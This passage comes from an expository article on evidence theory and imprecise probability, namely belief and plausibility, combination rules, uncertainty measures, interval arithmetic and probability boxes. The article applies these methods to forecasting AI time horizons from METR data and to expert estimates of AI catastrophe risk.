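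Lawson (2024), in *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability*, uses possibility distributions to forecast winter ozone pollution in Utah's Uinta Basin. The system uses rules about conditions such as calm wind and deep snow, each of which can be true to a degree. Lawson argues that forecasters can warn people earlier because predicting that an event is possible is easier than predicting that it is probable. These warnings are less specific, and Lawson recommends them mainly for cautious users near the limit of what anyone can predict. The same trade-off applies to distant questions about AI, though Lawson does not discuss them.

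A mass function also defines a credal set, which contains every probability distribution that lies between belief and plausibility for every claim. To build one of these distributions, the forecaster splits each mass among the members of its set in any proportion. In the example, moving all the mass to band 2 gives certainty of band 2. Another split gives a quarter to each band:

- Divide the 0.5 equally between bands 1 and 2.
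- Divide the 0.3 equally between bands 3 and 4.
- Divide the 0.2 equally between bands 3 and 4.

So the credal set contains both a forecast that puts all the probability on one outcome and a uniform forecast. For a bare range, it contains every distribution on the range, and a set like that can lead to belief inertia.

### A proposal for AI catastrophe

AI researchers have long used evidence theory inside their systems, for example to classify data, but using it to judge the risks of AI itself is much newer. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (May 2026), Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed using belief and plausibility for expert judgements about AI catastrophe. "P(doom)" is shorthand for the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Lohn had not yet seen anyone explore these measures for AI risk. The brief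 does not cover capabilities, but the same arithmetic works for them.

Lohn uses a courtroom example to explain where masses can come from. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a suspect, the accusation supports a belief of 0.8 in the suspect's guilt. It gives no support to innocence, because an unreliable accusation carries no information either way, so the remaining 0.2 represents ignorance.

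Lohn illustrates the mixture of chance and ignorance with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because one side certainly has a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because all three unseen sides might have one too. Lohn writes this as the triplet [C, N, I] = [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance.

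To turn the triplet into a probability, Lohn divides C by C + N. Researchers in evidence theory often use other methods. The pignistic transformation, named after the Latin for a wager, divides each mass equally among the members of its set. The plausibility transformation divides each outcome's plausibility by the sum of all the plausibilities. The die has a different probability of showing a star under each method:

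| Method | Calculation | Probability of a star |
|---|---|---|
| Lohn's formula | (1/6) ÷ (1/6 + 2/6) | 1/3 (33%) |
| Pignistic transformation | 1/6 + ½ × 3/6 | 5/12 (42%) |
| Plausibility transformation | (4/6) ÷ (4/6 + 5/6) | 4/9 (44%) |

Lohn's formula amounts to assuming that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones, while the pignistic transformation gives each unseen side an even chance of a star. Lohn says in a footnote that ignorance is effectively a uniform prior of 0.5, but an even chance on each unseen side gives 5/12, not his 1/3.

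The methods differ more on the capability example. For "64 hours or more", the triplet is [0, 0.5, 0.5]. Lohn's formula gives a probability of zero, the pignistic transformation gives 30% and the plausibility transformation gives 37%. The last two results also depend on how the forecaster divides the range. With only two bands, below and above 64 hours, they become 25% and 33%. The principle of indifference fails because of the same dependence, so a mass function doesn't provide a neutral way to derive a probability either.

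### The 250-fold disagreement

Lohn applies the triplets to a study of experts who disagreed about existential catastrophe from AI. A "concerned" group put the probability at 0.25, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001, which is 250 times lower. He shows that both groups could still have the same belief in catastrophe:

| | Catastrophe (C) | No catastrophe (N) | Ignorance (I) | Plausibility of catastrophe |
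|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 |

Lohn constructed these triplets to show that it is mathematically possible for the groups to agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it. A single probability fits infinitely many triplets, and he says an analyst cannot know which one an expert meant without asking another question. The experts' comments in the original study suggest that their beliefs did differ. The concerned group found it persuasive that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

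Lohn therefore recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. Their answers would show whether a low probability reflects good evidence of safety or very little evidence either way.

He expects that the high level of ignorance about AI may produce alarmingly large plausibilities and lead to more aggressive policy. Those plausibilities alone would be a weak reason to act, because someone who knows nothing about the dangers they can think of has to give every one of them a plausibility of 1. Plausibility matters to a decision only alongside the belief and the size of the possible harm.

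### Combining two sources

Evidence theory also has rules for combining independent sources. Most start by multiplying each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigning the product to the overlap between the two sets. If the sets do not overlap, the product counts towards the conflict, K. The rules differ in how they handle K.

- Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other masses by 1 − K, so that they again add up to one.
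- Yager's rule, from the computer scientist Ronald Yager, adds the conflict to ignorance.

Smets's rule leaves the conflict on the empty set. In the earlier example of this rule, two sources had a conflict of 0.3, which left masses of 0.3 on "16–128 hours", 0.2 on "256–1,024 hours" and 0.2 on the whole range. Dempster's rule turns these into 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. Yager's rule keeps the masses on the two narrower ranges and raises the mass on the whole range to 0.5.

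If two bare ranges overlap, both rules give their intersection, as in the previous section. If the ranges do not overlap, K is 1, so Dempster's rule requires division by zero and Yager's rule returns the whole set of possibilities, as if neither source had reported anything.

Lohn considers two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. The result depends on how the analyst treats the other 85% and 80%. If the analyst counts all of it as confidence that no catastrophe will occur, the triplets for catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The experts agree on catastrophe with a mass of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The conflict is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. Yager's rule assigns the conflict to ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the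 other masses by 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. The analyst could instead treat the remainder as ignorance, or give each expert a reliability of 30%, which multiplies the masses for catastrophe and no catastrophe by 0.3 and moves the rest to ignorance.

| Treatment of the remainder | Rule | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
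| All certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 30% reliability | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| 30% reliability | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The combined belief ranges from 0.03 to 0.32, although the experts gave the same two percentages each time. The result depends most on how the analyst treats the remainder, and the analyst has to guess at this unless they ask the experts.

Both rules assume that the experts provide independent evidence. If two experts have read the same articles, the rules count those articles twice. For such cases, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which raises each expert's masses to a power that serves as that expert's weight, multiplies the results across experts, and rescales them. With equal weights, pooling the two experts at 30% reliability gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7]. The belief in catastrophe, 0.052, lies between their individual figures of 0.045 and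 0.06, whereas Dempster's rule raised it above both.

Lohn calls it an important shortcoming that different rules can lead to "strange and varied outcomes", and says that no rule is always best. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known paradox, which can be recreated with capability bands. Suppose one source puts 0.99 on band 1 and 0.01 on band 2, while another puts 0.99 on band 4 and 0.01 on band 2. They overlap only on band 2, with a combined mass of 0.0001. Dempster's rule scales this up to 1, making band 2 certain although both sources gave it only 0.01. Yager's rule assigns the other 0.9999 to ignorance, which seems a better description of two sources that disagree so strongly.

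Lohn also accepts that experts who state beliefs and plausibilities are still trying to "quantify the unknowable". He thinks they might do worse than with probabilities, which analysts have had more practice using, or better if a source's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of its claims. He has no data on this, and his main argument is that the extra numbers communicate risk more clearly. That argument is reasonable for belief and plausibility from a single source, but much weaker for combined figures, which depend heavily on the rule used to combine them.

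### Measuring graded evidence

Hartley entropy is enough to measure the uncertainty in a bare range, but a mass function can be uncertain in two ways. Its mass may lie on large sets (non-specificity) or on sets that contradict each other (conflict). Since the early 1980s, researchers have proposed many generalised entropies to measure one or both. *Uncertainty Measures in Evidence Theory* (Pellegrini and Brunelli, 2026) collects 65 of them.

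The simplest measure of non-specificity comes from Didier Dubois and Henri Prade. It is the average Hartley entropy of the sets, weighted by their masses:

$$N(m) = \sum_{A} m(A)\,\log_2 |A| .$$

In the capability example, the sets have two, three and four members, so the sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.58 + 0.2 × 2, or 1.38 bits.

Yager's dissonance measures conflict. It replaces the probabilities in Shannon's formula with masses and plausibilities:

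$$E(m) = -\sum_{A} m(A)\,\log_2 Pl(A).$$

All three sets in the example contain band 2, so each has a plausibility of 1 and the dissonance is zero. If the 0.3 had been assigned to bands 3 and 4 alone, it would have conflicted with the 0.5 on bands 1 and 2, and the dissonance would have been 0.56 bits.

Upper and lower entropy use the credal set. They are the highest and lowest Shannon entropy H of any distribution p in the credal set $\mathcal{Q}$:

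$$S^*(\mathcal{Q}) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{Q}} H(p), \qquad S_*(\mathcal{Q}) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{Q}} H(p).$$

The example's credal set includes the uniform distribution, so its upper entropy is 2 bits. It also includes certainty of band 2, so its lower entropy is zero. (Anyone who looks these terms up should check the formula, because María Lamata and Serafín Moral gave the same names to two different measures in 1988.)

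Deng entropy, which the researcher Yong Deng introduced in 2016, is by far the most used generalised entropy, according to Pellegrini and Brunelli. It divides each mass by the number of non-empty subsets of its set:

$$E_D(m) = -\sum_{A} m(A)\,\log_2 \frac{m(A)}{2^{|A|}-1}.$$

A set of two bands has three non-empty subsets, a set of three has seven and a set of four has 15. The example therefore has a Deng entropy of $0.5\log_2 6 + 0.3\log_2 23.3 + 0.2\log_2 75$, which is 3.90 bits.

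The next table compares the example with two extremes. In total ignorance, all the mass is on the whole set of four bands. In the uniform distribution, each band has a mass of 0.25.

| Measure, in bits | Total ignorance | Capability example | Uniform distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-specificity | 2 | 1.38 | 0 |
| Dissonance | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Upper entropy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lower entropy | 0 | 0 | 2 |
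| Deng entropy | 3.91 | 3.90 | 2 |

The forecaster in the example has learned something, since "64 hours or more" has a plausibility of 0.5 instead of 1, but only non-specificity clearly separates the example from total ignorance. Upper entropy is the same for somebody who knows nothing and somebody who knows that the four bands are equally probable.

### Why upper entropy stays at 2 bits

The upper entropy falls below 2 bits only when the evidence excludes the uniform distribution. If the forecaster put 0.8 on bands 1 and 2 and left 0.2 uncommitted, the most even distribution in the credal set would give the four bands 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and the upper entropy would be 1.72 bits.

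Another formula would not solve this problem without giving up something else. Harmanec (2013), in *Toward a Characterization of Uncertainty Measure for the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, lists what a measure of total uncertainty should do:

- It should not depend on the names of the possibilities, or change when someone adds a possibility that has no support.
- It should change gradually when the masses change gradually.
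- It should be subadditive, so that two quantities together never have more uncertainty than the sum of the two, and additive if they do not interact.
- It should not fall when mass moves from a set to a larger set that contains it.
- It should give one bit to two equally probable possibilities, and also to two possibilities with all the mass on the pair.

Harmanec proves that any such measure equals Shannon entropy for a probability distribution and Hartley entropy for a bare range. He then finds a lower limit for every other case. The forecaster can start from any distribution in the credal set and recover the original mass function by moving mass from single possibilities back to the larger sets it came from. Uncertainty cannot fall at any step, so the total must be at least the Shannon entropy of that distribution. This is true for every distribution in the set, so the total must be at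 least the upper entropy.

The uncertainty also has an upper limit of 2 bits, because moving all the mass to the whole set cannot reduce the uncertainty, and total ignorance about four bands has a Hartley entropy of 2 bits. In the capability example, the lower limit is also 2 bits, so every measure that meets Harmanec's requirements must give 2 bits to the example, to total ignorance and to the uniform distribution.

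A forecaster who wants a total that changes with this evidence has to drop a requirement. George Klir and Arthur Ramer added non-specificity to a measure of conflict called discord, which counts partly overlapping sets as partly in conflict. In the example, discord is 0.41 bits, because {1,2} and {2,3,4} share only one band, and the total is 1.79 bits. That is below Harmanec's limit, so the measure must break at least one of his requirements. He says that earlier measures commonly fail subadditivity. A forecaster needs subadditivity when several capabilities are related, but may not need it when measuring uncertainty about only one.

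### The trouble with Deng entropy

Deng entropy can exceed the upper limit. Total ignorance gives $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, instead of 1 for two possibilities, and 3.91 bits instead of 2 for four bands. Deng entropy is also a poor guide to whether the forecaster has learned anything, because evidence can increase it. Suppose a forecaster starts from total ignorance, finds weak evidence against band 1, and moves 0.3 of the mass to the set of bands 2, 3 and 4. Non-specificity falls from 2 bits to 1.88, but Deng entropy rises from 3.91 bits to 4.46.

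Total ignorance falls far below the maximum. *Maximum Entropy of Random Permutation Set* (2022) gives the maximum as the logarithm of the sum of $2^{|A|}-1$ over all non-empty sets $A$. For four bands, this is $\log_2 65$, or 6.02 bits. To reach it, a forecaster would have to spread mass over all 15 non-empty sets, with only 23% on the whole set.

Some researchers defend a high maximum for the entropy of mass functions. *Fractal-based Belief Entropy* (2020) calls it "more rational" for this maximum to exceed that of Shannon entropy, though it concedes that Deng entropy is not monotone. The position has some logic, since a mass function can spread weight over 15 sets and a probability distribution over only four bands. *Higher order information volume of mass function* (2020) acknowledges that the meaning and maximum of Deng entropy are controversial. It proposes a new interpretation, in which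 the measure covers a period during which masses split into smaller sets, rather than describing the evidence at one moment.

That interpretation may justify the mathematics, but it does not help a forecaster who wants to know how uncertain a forecast is now. The forecaster could spend months ruling out possibilities and then report an increase in uncertainty.

### Too many measures

Pellegrini and Brunelli found that researchers had introduced 43 of the 65 measures in the past decade. They identify three from 2016, including Deng entropy, as the main models for this boom. Many of the newer measures are small variations on earlier ones, and their inventors often support them only with favourable numerical examples. Nobody has proved which basic properties many of them have. Pellegrini and Brunelli suggest that criticism of Deng entropy has had so little effect because of status quo bias,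 the tendency to stay with what is already in use. They don't list forecasting AI capabilities among the main applications of Deng entropy, which are combining data from several sensors, diagnosing faults, analysing how equipment fails and making decisions.

They also question the common practice of adding non-specificity to conflict. Nikhil Pal and colleagues did this in 1993 with

$$\sum_A m(A)\log_2\frac{1}{m(A)} + \sum_A m(A)\log_2|A| ,$$

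where the first sum stands for conflict and the second is Dubois and Prade's non-specificity. Adding them treats one bit of conflict as equal to one bit of non-specificity, and Pellegrini and Brunelli find this choice arbitrary because the two sums have different ranges. With four bands, conflict can reach 3.91 bits and non-specificity only 2. They add that other fields attach conditions to adding up separate criteria in this way, and that nobody working on these measures has discussed whether the conditions hold.

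In the capability example, the two sums are 1.49 and 1.38 bits, for a total of 2.86. This measure gives total ignorance only 2 bits, so it has the same fault as Deng entropy, which was developed from it. In 2018, Radim Jiroušek and Prakash Shenoy proposed a measure that puts the cases in a sensible order. It adds non-specificity to the Shannon entropy of the plausibility transformation, which gives 4 bits for total ignorance, 3.31 for the example and 2 for the uniform distribution. However, the scale no longer matches Hartley entropy, since four undifferentiated bands now have 4 bits instead of 2. The equal weights are also as arbitrary as before.

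Jiroušek and Shenoy also listed desirable properties for a measure of uncertainty. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2022) checks several older measures against these and notes that Yager's dissonance captures only the conflict part of uncertainty. Some researchers dispute even the most widely accepted properties. Pellegrini and Brunelli quote two who think a measure does not have to agree with Shannon entropy on probability distributions or with Hartley entropy on bare ranges.

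Pellegrini and Brunelli suspect the right measure depends on what belief means. If belief is a lower limit on a probability, a measure based on the credal set makes sense. If belief is the strength of the evidence, the measure should fit the rule for combining evidence. Some researchers think monotonicity does not fit Dempster's rule. Most people who propose a measure do not say which meaning they intend.

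Given these problems, it seems better to report non-specificity and a measure of conflict separately. The capability example has 1.38 bits of non-specificity and either 0 or 0.41 bits of conflict, depending on whether partly overlapping sets count as conflicting. Cases are harder to rank by two numbers than by one, but readers can see what each number measures.

### Axioms for credal sets

Machine learning researchers face a similar problem when several trained models give different probabilities for the same input. They often treat the models' predictions as a credal set and want to know how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. Chau and colleagues, whose ten predictors appeared earlier, use six axioms for a measure of epistemic uncertainty:

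1. It is never negative and has an upper limit.
2. It changes continuously.
3. It does not fall when the lower probability of every event falls or stays the same (monotonicity).
4. It equals zero for a single probability distribution.
5. It is subadditive.
6. It is additive for independent quantities.

According to Chau and colleagues, the generalised Hartley measure meets all six. It extends Dubois and Prade's non-specificity to credal sets by calculating masses from the lower probabilities. The volume of the credal set does not satisfy additivity.

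They also say that the difference between upper and lower entropy fails monotonicity. This is true only if we compare credal sets by their lower probabilities, which two different sets can share. If one set contains another, the larger set's upper entropy is at least as high and its lower entropy at least as low, so the difference cannot be smaller. Another weakness is that the difference is 2 bits in the capability example, the same as for total ignorance.

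Chau and colleagues propose a measure of their own, maximum mean imprecision. It is the largest gap between the upper and lower expected value of any function in a chosen class. The simplest class contains only yes-or-no claims, and for a mass function the measure is then

$$\max_A \big[Pl(A) - Bel(A)\big].$$

It always meets the first four axioms, and meets the last two under further conditions on the functions, the lower probabilities and the kind of independence.

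González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, measure distances between probability distributions instead. They define total uncertainty as the distance from the credal set to the nearest certain forecast, measured from the farthest distribution in the set. They define epistemic uncertainty as half the largest distance between any two distributions in the set. They report the uncertainty due to chance as an interval, because the distributions in the set may differ in how random they make the outcome. They object to measures that find one component by subtracting another from the total, because the remainder has no clear meaning.

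The capability example supports this objection, because two common measures of the uncertainty due to chance give different results. Subtracting the generalised Hartley measure from the upper entropy gives 0.62 bits, while the lower entropy is zero.

González-García and colleagues keep the axioms on limits, continuity and monotonicity, and require only that a measure for a single distribution depend on that distribution alone. They leave out subadditivity and additivity because they are interested in one prediction at a time. They instead require that the measure can be calculated from the extreme points of the credal set alone. Their total and epistemic measures meet all five axioms. Upper entropy meets the first four but not the fifth, because calculating it requires an iterative search.

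### What the new measures add for a forecaster

Both groups tested their measures on classifiers, programs that sort images or other data into categories. Nobody knows the true uncertainty of a prediction, so they discarded the predictions with the highest measured uncertainty and checked whether the rest were more accurate. In Chau and colleagues' tests, their measure did almost exactly as well as the generalised Hartley measure and better than the entropy difference. González-García and colleagues used 64 datasets. On the 59 with ten categories or fewer, their epistemic measure averaged 86.8, compared with 87.1 for the generalised Hartley measure and 79.5 for the entropy difference. Their measure took an average of 0.004 seconds per dataset, and the generalised Hartley measure took 8.7 seconds.

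The speed matters when there are 100 categories, because the generalised Hartley measure needs a sum over every subset, but it matters much less to a forecaster with four bands and 15 subsets. The tests also used thousands of predictions with known answers, while a forecaster may have only one question and wait years for the answer.

The simplest versions of the new measures fail to distinguish the capability example from total ignorance. The claim "band 2" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, so maximum mean imprecision is 1, as it is for total ignorance. González-García and colleagues' simplest distance, total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same claim. With this distance, total uncertainty is 1 and epistemic uncertainty is 0.5, both in the example and under total ignorance. Total uncertainty does distinguish ignorance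 from the uniform distribution, for which it is 0.75.

Total variation ignores the order of the bands, so a disagreement between bands 1 and 2 counts as much as one between bands 1 and 4. For ordered categories, González-García and colleagues mention the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the probability that has to move by the distance it moves. If neighbouring bands are one step apart, total ignorance has an epistemic uncertainty of 1.5 steps, half the distance from band 1 to band 4. In the capability example, the lowest forecast in the credal set puts 70% on band 1 and 30% on band 2, while the highest puts 50% on band 2 and 50% on band 4. They are 1.7 steps apart, so the epistemic uncertainty is half that, 0.85 steps. This measure does reflect what the forecaster has learned, but it needs a distance between bands. Treating each doubling as one step is a choice of scale that benchmark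 scores may not support.

If the question is only whether the horizon will reach 64 hours, the forecaster can avoid choosing a scale. The belief that it will is 0 and the plausibility is 0.5, so the gap between them is 0.5, down from 1 under total ignorance. This gap is the ignorance in Lohn's triplet. For a question with two answers, González-García and colleagues' epistemic uncertainty is half the gap.

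## Projecting a range of capabilities into the future

To forecast next year's AI capabilities, a forecaster usually has to combine several uncertain quantities, such as how capable the best model is now and how fast models improve. Interval arithmetic does this with ranges. It finds the lowest and highest results that any combination of the inputs could produce:

$$[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\;b+d], \qquad [a,b]-[c,d]=[a-d,\;b-c].$$

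When the range $[c, d]$ is subtracted from $[a, b]$, the lowest result is $a - d$. If all the numbers are positive, the product of the two ranges is $[ac, bd]$. If every input lies within its range, the true result must lie within the calculated range, however the inputs are related. The drawback is that the calculated range includes every worst-case combination, even one that requires all the inputs to be at their extremes together.

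### A one-year projection

Suppose the time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time) starts at S hours and doubles every D days. After a year it will be

$$H = S \times 2^{365/D}.$$

This example uses METR's figures as inputs. The starting range is 8.5 to 55 hours, METR's 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview. The doubling time ranges from 89 to 207 days, based on two of METR's trend fits. The 89-day figure comes from the January 2026 fit to models from 2024 onwards, and the 207-day figure corresponds to the doubling time of about seven months that Kwa and colleagues found for models since 2019.

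Other fits fall in between. A dashboard by Dror Poleg, based on METR's results file, gives a doubling time of about 188 days for all years and 129 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, gives about three and a half months for recent models.

The lowest result combines a starting horizon of 8.5 hours with the slow doubling time. The horizon then doubles 1.76 times in a year, growing by a factor of 3.4 to about 29 hours. The highest result combines a starting horizon of 55 hours with the fast doubling time. The horizon then doubles 4.10 times in a year, growing by a factor of 17.2 to about 944 hours. The highest result is 33 times the lowest.

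A forecaster who prefers probabilities could treat the same inputs as independent 95% intervals. In the calculation below, the logarithm of the starting value and the number of doublings per year are assumed to be normally distributed.

| Method | After one year | Span | After two years | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 29–944 hours | 33-fold | 98–16,200 hours | 165-fold |
| Independent normal inputs (95% interval) | 48–568 hours | 12-fold | 194–8,200 hours | 42-fold |

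None of these figures is a serious forecast. Most of the starting range is above 16 hours, and METR considers values that high unreliable when they are measured with the tasks used for the Mythos Preview estimate. A serious forecast should start from the November 2026 results of Kinniment and colleagues, because METR's newer suite includes much longer tasks.

Interval arithmetic covers every value of S and D within the bounds, but the result still depends on the formula being right. METR uses an exponential trend because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. However, an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential at first, and METR says small differences in the early data can lead to wildly different estimates of where such a curve levels off.

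A projection for METR's tasks also does not carry over to other work. Naam argues that such extrapolations greatly overestimate what models can do on real research tasks. He found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. In its November update, METR also tested judgement by asking models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful.

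### Why independence narrows the forecast

On a logarithmic scale, the multiplication becomes an addition. The start is uncertain by 2.69 doublings, and growth over the year by another 2.34. Interval arithmetic adds the two widths to get 5.03 doublings, which is the 33-fold span. For independent normal inputs, the widths combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

$$\sqrt{2.69^2+2.34^2}=3.57 \text{ doublings},$$

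a span of about 12-fold. The result is narrower because independent errors often cancel. A high start may come with slow growth, and only rarely will both inputs be near the top of their ranges. The chance that both exceed their 95% intervals at the top is 1 in 1,600.

How much the forecast narrows depends on which quantities the forecaster assumes are independent. The 12-fold span assumes one growth rate for the whole year. If each month had its own independent growth rate, within the same limits, fast months would offset slow ones and the span would fall to about sevenfold. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty would come from the starting value, which is uncertain by a factor of 6.5. The range would still be 29 to 944 hours, because every month could be fast or every month could be slow.

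### When one cause moves several inputs

The starting horizon and the growth rate may not be independent. If good models help researchers build better ones, a high starting horizon will tend to come with fast growth. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on a METR study of this effect inside Anthropic. On the company's own benchmark index, models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered this figure very uncertain. The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic removed from the public version most of what METR had found most useful.

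A single measurement error can also affect more than one input to a projection. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that to measure a model, METR needs some tasks the model can solve and some it can't, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. If METR overestimated the latest models, both the projection's starting point and the recent growth rate are too high.

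Some errors affect only one input. A systematic error in the human task times shifts every horizon, but ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR's more skilled testers attempted the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

Correlation between the inputs changes the probabilistic forecast considerably. A correlation of 0 means the inputs have no linear relationship, which for these normal inputs means they are independent, and a correlation of 1 means they rise and fall together exactly.

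| Correlation between start and growth | Span after one year | Span after two years |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6-fold | 17-fold |
| 0 | 12-fold | 42-fold |
| 0.5 | 21-fold | 88-fold |
| 1 | 33-fold | 165-fold |

With a correlation of 1, the 95% interval has the same endpoints as the range, but the probabilistic forecast still leaves a 5% chance of a result outside them.

A negative correlation is also possible. A model far ahead of the trend might be followed by slower growth while the trend catches up. If start and growth always moved in exactly opposite directions, the range would shrink to 146–187 hours, because the combinations that produce 29 and 944 hours could not occur. Forecasters would need strong evidence to claim this. For AI research, a positive correlation seems more plausible than independence or a negative correlation, so the 12-fold span is probably too narrow for these inputs.

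Interval arithmetic covers every combination of inputs within their bounds, but not an input outside them. If growth became 1.9 times as fast as the 89-day trend, the horizon would double every 47 days, and the highest result after a year would be about 12,200 hours instead of 944. The Anthropic study used a different index, so this is only an illustration. Growth could also slow. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but was not confident in that conclusion.

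### When the same quantity appears twice

Interval arithmetic can also make a range wider than the inputs justify if the same quantity appears more than once in a calculation. For example, suppose S is between 8.5 and 55 hours. S − S is zero, but the subtraction rule gives −46.5 to 46.5 hours because it allows the first S to be 8.5 while the second is 55.

The same thing happens if a forecaster uses the projections to calculate growth during the second year. Dividing the two-year range, 98 to 16,200 hours, by the one-year range, 29 to 944 hours, gives a growth factor between 0.1 and about 560. The low end would mean the horizon shrank by about 90%, which is impossible with a positive doubling time. It comes from dividing a two-year projection that assumes a low start and slow growth by a one-year projection that assumes a high start and fast growth.

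Algebra solves this problem because the start cancels out, leaving a growth factor of $2^{365/D}$, or 3.4 to 17.2. The original formula for H contains S and D only once each, so 29 to 944 hours is the exact range for the stipulated bounds. A formula that repeats a quantity also gives an exact range if the quantity moves the result in the same direction each time, as when a forecaster multiplies by the same growth factor twice.

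Rewriting the formula cannot remove a connection between two inputs, such as the starting point and the doubling time. A forecaster can use that connection to narrow the range only with evidence that some combinations of values cannot occur.

### What the projected range cannot say

The range of 29 to 944 hours does not show which values are more likely. A horizon of 944 hours requires two extreme inputs at once, while many combinations of inputs lead to about 165 hours. However, treating the number of combinations as evidence of likelihood would mean assuming the uniform distribution again.

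The range has no expected value either. Its midpoint is 486 hours if measured in hours and 165 hours if measured in doublings, and a distribution over the range can have an average anywhere between its ends. The independent normal inputs give a median of 165 hours and a higher average of 201 hours, because a few very high outcomes pull the average up.

The range also cannot give the chance of exceeding 256 hours, which is 24% if the inputs are independent and 31% if their correlation is 1.

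A probability distribution can express much more than a range, as one published forecast shows. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the highest 50% time horizon at the end of that year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives her median as 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median higher because recent growth might have been faster.

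Interval arithmetic would have given a much vaguer answer. Applying the same two doubling times for 400 days to METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, then the leading model, gives a range of about 7 to 460 hours. Cotra responded to the doubt about the trend by moving her median a few hours, whereas this range fully includes both trends and both ends of the starting interval. It does not require a judgement about which trend will continue, but it also cannot show that 20 hours might be likelier than 400.

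### Probability boxes

A probability box, or p-box, lets a forecaster use probabilities for one input and a range for another. For every possible value of the forecast quantity, it gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the quantity will be no higher than that value. Engineers and risk analysts use p-boxes for problems such as tracking space debris.

METR's interval for the projection's starting value has some statistical basis, because it comes from resampling test results. The choice between doubling times of 89 and 207 days has no comparable basis, because the two figures come from fits to different periods. A forecaster could therefore use a normal distribution for the logarithm of the starting value and keep the doubling time as a range.

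Whatever the doubling time is, the horizon after a year will be between 3.4 and 17.2 times its starting value. Multiplying the distribution of starting values by 3.4 gives one edge of the box, and multiplying it by 17.2 gives the other. These limits hold however growth is related to the starting value, so the calculation does not assume that the two are independent.

| Horizon after one year | Range | Probability box | Independent normal inputs |
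|---|---|---|---|
| Over 32 hours | Possible | 96% to nearly 100% | 99.5% |
| Over 128 hours | Possible | 12% to 99% | 66% |
| Over 256 hours | Possible | 0.4% to 78% | 24% |
| Over 512 hours | Possible | Nearly 0% to 25% | 4% |
| Over 1,000 hours | Impossible | Nearly 0% to 2% | 0.2% |

Unlike the range, the box supports the claims that the horizon is very likely to pass 32 hours and has at most a one in four chance of passing 512 hours. Its bounds on the chance of passing 128 or 256 hours are wide. It puts the expected value between 82 and 416 hours. All of these results depend on the distribution chosen for the start.

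A p-box can also combine two distributions when the dependence between them is unknown. Kolmogorov asked what could be said about the distribution of a sum in that case, and mathematicians found the answer in the early 1980s. If both inputs of the projection are normally distributed and their dependence is unknown, the chance of passing 256 hours could be anywhere from nearly 0% to 62%. Assuming independence gives the single figure of 24%.

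A p-box is a simple kind of credal set. It is usually much easier to calculate with than other credal sets, but it may include distributions that the evidence rules out.

### Monte Carlo simulation of AI risk

Many risk analysts instead give every input a distribution and use Monte Carlo simulation. A program draws a value for each input, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that pass a threshold is an estimate of the probability of passing it.

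*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to estimate how much AI increases the damage from cyberattacks. Each of its nine models calculates the expected economic damage per year from the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it causes. Nine security experts estimated these factors for one type of attack in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Language models playing the part of experts produced estimates on a larger scale.

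The experts gave a central estimate and a confidence interval for each factor, assuming AI had reached a particular benchmark score. Murray and colleagues fitted distributions to these answers and connected the factors in a Bayesian network, which specifies the quantities that each quantity directly depends on. This handles part of the common-cause problem, because a higher benchmark score can raise several factors together. Each run of the simulation also draws all the factors from the same expert, so if an expert is pessimistic about every factor, the run reflects that.

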